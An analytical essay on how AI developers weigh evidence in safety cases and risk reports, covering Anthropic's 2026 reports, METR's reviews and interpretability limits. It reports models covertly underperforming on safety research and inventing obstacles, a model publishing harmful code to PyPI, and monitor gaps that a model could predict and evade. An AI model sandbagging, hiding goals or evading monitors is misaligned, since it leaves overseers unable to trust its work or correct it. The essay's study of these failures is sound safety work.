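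This argument is about convincing others that a model is dangerous, as someone must do to get a company to withdraw it. It applies less strongly to a safety case, because there the developer has to convince others that the model is safe. An unexplained flag counts as a defeater, even if it proves nothing, when it is credible enough that reviewers expect an answer. To judge its credibility, they need to know how often the tool is wrong.

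Neel Nanda, who helped popularise interpretability research, argued in 2025 that neither internal nor behavioural methods will provide high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people. He had previously believed that reading a model's internals was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. Present tools make errors, and models store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. Showing that a model is not deceptive is even harder, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda would be shocked if probes reached more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. He still recommends using internal tools as one of several imperfect defences, partly because they can improve behavioural tests.

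One argument for giving internal evidence more weight is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could tell testers what they hoped to hear and behave exactly like a safe model in every behavioural test. Faking its internal computations seems harder. Companies also train their models intensively to sound friendly and honest, so what a commercial model says about itself may be a worse guide than its activations.

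If, as before, 30% of models with a hidden objective behave strategically and pass every behavioural test, the probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit and a clean red team is 2.6%. A clean result from a third behavioural test, which catches 60% of the non-strategic models with a hidden objective and has a 10% false-alarm rate, would lower this only to 2.4%. A clean result from an activation tool with the same rates would instead lower it from 2.6% to 1.2%, provided that the tool catches strategic models as often as ordinary ones and errs independently of the behavioural tests.

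That proviso is the weak point, because success on planted flaws does not establish it. The three white-box tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested on natural behaviour added nothing to what an assessor could learn from the transcript. Internal evidence may still be valuable, which is a good reason to keep running the tools and to investigate what they flag. It does not justify basing a safety case mainly on a clean result, because the strength of that evidence depends on how often the tool detects models that hide their aims, and nobody has measured that.

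The most useful response to an internal flag is often to look for behaviour that would confirm it. The developer could give the red team the probe's most suspicious transcripts and ask it to search for a realistic situation in which the model does clear harm. The Redwood essay warns that enough searching might make any model look misaligned, so the team should run the same search, with the same effort, on models it believes are aligned.

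## How AI companies combine the evidence now

Anthropic's risk reports end in ratings such as "very low", which the company reaches by written argument. By its own description, staff state a set of claims, give the evidence for each and judge what the claims add up to, without a pooling formula or numerical weights. They must also decide how much each piece of evidence should affect the rating and whether two pieces count separately. Three reports from 2026 show how they made those decisions as the models became more capable and the evidence less reassuring.

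### Three claims about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the chance that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, would tamper with an organisation's research, code or decisions in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's safety policy required extra measures once a model's ability to automate AI research passed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that ruling out that a model had passed it had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic wrote about the sabotage risk itself so that it would not rely only on those assessments.

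Anthropic's main argument is that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goal that it pursues consistently across situations. The company claims that its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with such a goal, that its tests found no evidence of one, and that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide one from those tests. It considers none of these claims sufficient alone, but given all three, it judges such a goal very unlikely.

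The three claims correspond to a prior, a verdict and a hit rate, though Anthropic does not put it this way. Suppose "relatively unlikely" means 10%, and "very unlikely" means that 5% of models with such a goal could hide it. Suppose also that the tests find every goal a model can't hide and never raise a false alarm. The clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, which lowers the odds of such a goal from 1/9 to 1/180, a probability of 0.6%. If 30% of such models could hide the goal, the probability would be 3.2%. The strength of the clean result therefore depends almost entirely on the third claim.

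Anthropic gives three arguments for the prior. The first is that Opus 4.6 is similar in training and ability to its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5. Many people had used Opus 4.5 and would probably have seen warning signs if it had been pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic concedes that this argument cannot cover every future model, and that a model too cautious to risk getting caught would show no such signs.

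The second argument is that training gave the model little incentive to seek power. To check this, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 read the code for each of its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, and score from 0 to 100 how far each might encourage power-seeking or broad influence over the world. None scored above 18. These scores add a numerical measure to what Anthropic calls a claim driven by researchers' intuition, but nobody can convert a score of 18 into a probability without knowing how Opus 4.5 scores environments that do encourage power-seeking.

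The third argument comes from attempts to train misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to normal training did not readily produce a model with a consistent or subtle bad goal. In one study, researchers used heavy-handed methods to plant a goal and then needed intensive further training to stop the model from readily confessing it. Most of these experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic treats them as only some evidence.

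The company considered its case somewhat weaker against the model having a dangerous goal that appears only in certain situations, because the evidence depends on which scenarios the tests include. For this possibility, it relied more on monitoring and on a fourth claim, that Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while monitored. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

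### METR's doubt about the third claim

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to an unredacted report and other materials. It published reviews of two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. The second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

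METR accepted the overall conclusion but was unsure whether the model could hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. In the calculation above, METR's doubt would mean raising the 5% to, for example, 30%, which gives a probability of 3.2%. If half of the models that could hide misaligned goals from the tests would have revealed them during those weeks, the uneventful use would lower the probability to 1.6%.

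METR and Anthropic reached the same rating using partly different evidence. The difference matters because evidence from a model's public use comes too late to justify releasing that model. Someone who doubted the third claim in early February would have had to decide without that evidence. It can support the release of a similar successor, as experience with Opus 4.5 did for Opus 4.6, but it is less useful when the next model is much more capable.

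Because Anthropic had stated its claims separately, METR could accept the rating and still dispute one of the reasons for it. A single probability would have hidden that disagreement.

### Two pillars for Claude Mythos Preview

The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a larger step. To cause harm, a model must attempt a harmful action and succeed despite monitoring and security. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model on 7 April, Anthropic assesses these two conditions separately and calls them the two pillars of its estimate. It applies both to six specific ways harm could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

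For the first pillar, the company uses its alignment audit, trial use by staff, checks on the training tasks and data, experience with earlier models, and tests of whether the model can act covertly. For the second, it uses the same tests of covert ability and evidence about the design and coverage of its monitoring and security. It describes its sources as "often independent".

The tests of covert ability count towards both pillars, which makes the pillars dependent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is good at acting covertly. If it isn't, let the chance of a harmful attempt be 1% and the chance that an attempt succeeds be 5%. If it is, let these chances be 10% and 80%, because such a model could have hidden its intentions from the audit and could also evade the monitors. Weighted by how likely each case is, the chances average 1.45% for an attempt and 8.75% for success. Multiplying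 these averages gives a 0.13% chance of a successful harmful attempt. Multiplying the chances within each case and then averaging gives the correct figure of 0.45%, about three and a half times as high.

Anthropic matched some of its evidence to specific causes of misalignment, which helps show where sources overlap. Monitoring the training data should reveal a fault that training directly rewarded, and may reveal one that developed from a milder fault that training rewarded. It cannot be expected to reveal bad habits from the model's first stage of training, faults that arise from the balance of many harmless examples, or a model that deliberately produces innocent-looking data. For those causes, clean training data is hardly evidence, so the judgment depends mainly on the audit and on monitoring of real use.

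The update also explains why likelihood ratios would have been hard to calculate. Anthropic checked its training tasks for flaws before using them and fixed many problems, but it had not measured how well the check worked, and it knew that some faulty tasks got through. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors posed no significant danger with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

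In one case, Anthropic did give less weight to the argument from continuity with previous models, because the gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. That change was in the right direction, but Anthropic described it only in words, so a reader can't tell whether it reduced the argument's weight by a tenth or by most of it. The final rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

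### The August report as a sum of risks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most formal of the three. It covers models that existed on 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds and breaks down the risk from each:

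risk = chance that it is present × expected harm if present × share of harm not prevented

Known misalignment is any kind the company has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, which would affect behaviour across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, which appears in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and expected harm | Prevention of catastrophic harm |
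|---|---|---|
| Known | present in current models, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | presence is very unlikely (Claim 3) | somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | expected harm is low (Claim 4) | likely (Claim 5) |

Two further claims cover what the sum leaves out. Claim 7 is that the report's list of eight routes to harm is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

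The division helps settle apparent conflicts. Rule-breaking to finish a task is evidence for the first row, while a clean audit bears mainly on the other two. But the categories are hard to apply to a strategic model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the "context" could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model might pursue a bad goal throughout ordinary use and still count as context-dependent. An assessor who put it in the third row would be relying on the claim that harm is likely to be prevented, even though this is the model most likely to defeat the safeguards.

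In Claim 5, Anthropic argues that for most kinds of harm inside the company, a misaligned model would make several attempts, some of them monitored, and that staff would detect at least one and could then prevent the harm. One monitor checks a random quarter of certain potentially consequential steps by coding agents. If it were the only safeguard and caught 40% of the harmful steps it checked, each attempt would have a 10% chance of detection. The chance of catching at least one would be 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22.

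That calculation assumes that the attempts occur at random and that the monitor's misses are independent. Anthropic acknowledged that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. Mowshowitz also notes that a second filter, which cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, discarded most of the true alarms in two of the company's tests. If the filter consistently discards alarms about the same kind of harmful action, repeating that action would not make detection much more likely.

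### Four arguments for one claim

Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four separate arguments, each with its own rating in Anthropic's report.

| Source of the argument | Rating of unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | unlikely |
| Attempts to train misaligned models on purpose | somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training that these models received | somewhat unlikely |
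| The alignment assessment | unlikely |

The combined rating is stronger than any of the four, so it cannot be an average. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 25%. The linear pool gives 17.5% and the logarithmic pool 16.1%, both above 10%. Anthropic must be treating the arguments as at least partly separate evidence, like the legs of a multi-legged safety case.

Multiplying them requires a prior probability, which these ratings do not supply. If the prior is one in three, the four arguments together lower the probability to 1.1%, which fits "very unlikely". If the prior is 10%, the two "unlikely" ratings leave it unchanged and the two "somewhat unlikely" ratings raise it to 50%. Anthropic clearly intends all four arguments to be reassuring, so its implied prior is above 25% on this reading of the words. Stating that prior would let a reviewer check whether the conclusion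 follows.

### Why so much rests on covert capabilities

The multiplication is valid only if the four arguments don't fail together, but they could if the models have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic defines these as the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to evaluate and restrain the models, and Claim 1 of the August report is that the models are unlikely to have them. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if someone would have noticed their misbehaviour, and the alignment assessment only if the model could not fake it. Clean training data is weak evidence about a model that can hide its reasoning during training. Anthropic acknowledged that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too.

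Suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, whether or not the model is misaligned, and that all four arguments are worthless if Claim 1 is false. With a prior of one in three, the probability of pervasive misalignment is then 5.6% instead of 1.1%. More clean evidence of the same kind could not lower it below 4.8%, because a model with strong covert capabilities would produce that evidence too. To lower it further, Anthropic would need better evidence for Claim 1 or a test that works even if Claim 1 is false.

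The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests of whether models can reason without visible text, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose the right moment to act. Models do badly on these tests, but a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. A model with strong covert capabilities might also be able to hide them, so the tests are least reliable when those capabilities are strong, which is when accurate results matter most. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that it may have underestimated these capabilities and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

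The claim is still more than circular reasoning, because covert skill probably develops gradually. It would be surprising if a model that failed at simple secret-keeping across many kinds of test had hidden a high level of skill in all of them. But a company has to make the argument again for every new model, and Anthropic warns that the relevant abilities could change suddenly as models get larger.

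### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which includes the Opus 4.6 sabotage argument, rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". In August the company rated the risk from misalignment "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

Anthropic wrote that its claims supported a rating of "very low" for the risks they covered, but that it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. It judged that the argument itself might be wrong. A series of events that the company had failed to anticipate or notice is a good reason to think so, even if none of them disproves a particular claim. According to Mowshowitz, one evaluation had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic found the resulting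 attacks on real websites only after events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review.

Sources also conflicted in the incident that most worried Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, a public website that supplies most add-on software for the Python programming language. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. But Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the internet was real, and thought the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

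The experiment showed that, at least in the edited versions, the model's belief was not what kept it from behaving harmfully. For safety, this was more useful to know than what the model had believed in the original run, which the experiment didn't settle. Averaging the written reasoning with the evidence from the environment would not have revealed that the belief wasn't preventing harm.

In February, Anthropic had rated another category, help with new chemical and biological weapons, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which kept the level of risk separate from the confidence in it. In August, greater uncertainty about misalignment raised the rating itself. Both approaches are defensible, but a reader comparing the two misalignment ratings cannot tell how much of the change reflects a higher estimate and how much reflects a wider range of plausible values. If "very low" means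 0.5% and "low" means 3%, the change is equivalent to new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.

Mowshowitz found another problem with the overall rating of "very low". Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. If "low" means the same thing throughout, the overall rating could not be "very low", whatever the other claims supported. Adding up numerical estimates would have exposed this.

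### METR's reviews of the August report

Outside reviewers examined two parts of the August report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

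Such a review can reveal faulty reasoning, but it cannot supply independent evidence about the models. If a monitoring figure in the report was wrong, the reviewers relied on the same wrong figure. Because their judgment and Anthropic's are based on the same evidence, the logarithmic pool is a suitable way to combine them.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's check before publication. A veto does little damage when everyone knows that a review is under way, because its disappearance would be a warning, but it does more damage when the review is secret. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones. One approval multiplies the odds that a report is unsound by 0.25. If a developer secretly commissioned three independent reviews and published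 only an approval, that approval would be weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.49.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), used much more evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had also concluded that the models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but METR thought it plausible that they already had.

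METR could consistently accept the risk rating and doubt the finding about the threshold, because the two judgments concern different questions. Five days later, Anthropic changed its position and announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not adopt METR's doubt about the July models.

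### Covert underperformance at OpenAI

OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases for training in September 2026. In November, it published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which describes one of the clearest conflicts between safety tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed this. OpenAI then published *How we measure alignment* in December.

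OpenAI staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To check for a pattern, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. If the safety versions had simply been harder, the earlier model should have done worse on them too.

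The monitors and the matched tasks disagreed because they could detect different things. A monitor checks a single piece of work for signs of misconduct, and weak work usually looks like an honest failure. Failing a task is only 1.07 times (90/84) as probable under the safety framing as under the other, so one failure is very weak evidence about intent. The difference shows only over many tasks: if tasks were independent, a test would need about 490 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size at the usual 5% significance level.

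Averaging the results from the monitor and the matched tasks would have been badly misleading. If a monitor flags 10% of deliberately weak work and 1% of honest work, it passes 90% of the former and 99% of the latter. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.91 and offers almost no reassurance. The matched tasks should have been given most of the weight in judging whether the model underperformed, although they could not show which individual failures were deliberate.

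OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the drop. It was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI said that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. That affects how to interpret the model's motive, but the concealment is a problem for a safety case whatever the motive. If a developer uses a model to help test its successors, covertly poor work could weaken several later sources of evidence at once.

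### Probabilities, weights, dependence and dissent

Anthropic's three reports differ more in how they treat dependence and dissent than in how they express probability.

| | Opus 4.6 report | Mythos Preview update | August report |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic states the risk | in words | in words | in words, as a sum of terms |
| Weights | no claim is sufficient alone | less weight on earlier models | four arguments with separate ratings |
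| Dependence | considers collusion between models and training that spoils the tests | calls sources "often independent" and considers the same two problems | accepts that many claims fail if Claim 1 does |
| Unwelcome evidence | leaves some remaining risk for safeguards to manage | rates risk higher than for earlier models | raises the rating to "low" |
| Who sets the rating | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

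METR also gives the verdicts in its reviews in words, such as "low" and "plausible". It publishes its disagreements but does not set Anthropic's rating. Anthropic says that in April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested one for the August report. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate sections on risk report procedures, outside review and governance.

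The August report also includes a review of its argument by Claude, which raises the concern that what the alignment assessment measures may have influenced training. Including the review lets readers see disagreement with the report's argument. But Claude is closely related to the models under review, so it may miss flaws it shares with them even if it finds others.

The process is quicker for decisions about internal use. Before staff began using Model 2 widely, Anthropic held a much shorter review, which consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. A short review is understandable because there is little experience of use to examine at that stage. But prior assumptions also influence the decision most at that stage, so writing them down would help most then.

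### Written judgment or an explicit pool

The best reason to rely on written judgment is that most of the numbers needed for a pooling formula do not exist. Nobody has measured how often an alignment assessment misses a natural hidden goal, or how often the assessment and internal monitoring fail together. To use a formula, staff would have to invent these figures, and the precise result might hide how weak they were. A written judgment can also include evidence that is hard to score, such as the discovery that a company overlooked thousands of test runs with internet access.

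Written judgments have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Anyone who concludes that four arguments make a flaw "very unlikely" has assumed a prior, a strength for each argument and some degree of independence between them. The August ratings fit a probability of about 1% under one set of assumptions and 50% under another. A phrase like "very low" also leaves the decision unclear. If a missed problem is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold for holding a model is about a 0.1% chance of a problem. A reader who takes "very low" to mean 1% would hold the model, and one who takes it to mean 0.01% would release it.

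Informal judgment can also hide how few people it rests on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because the models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The staff knew the work well but shared an employer, tools and much of their experience. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, the 16 answers would have been worth about 2.3 independent ones. There was also no record of how accurate they had been on similar questions with known answers.

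No company knows enough to pool everything in a risk report. The written argument is worth keeping because it let METR dispute one claim and accept the rest. But the company could add a range of probabilities to each claim, state the prior, and calculate the total twice, once assuming the main arguments are independent and once assuming they all fail if Claim 1 is false. In the earlier example, those calculations give 1.1% and 5.6%. If both results fall on the same side of the threshold for release, the missing numbers don't matter much. If they fall on opposite sides, the decision depends on Claim 1, and the next test should examine it.
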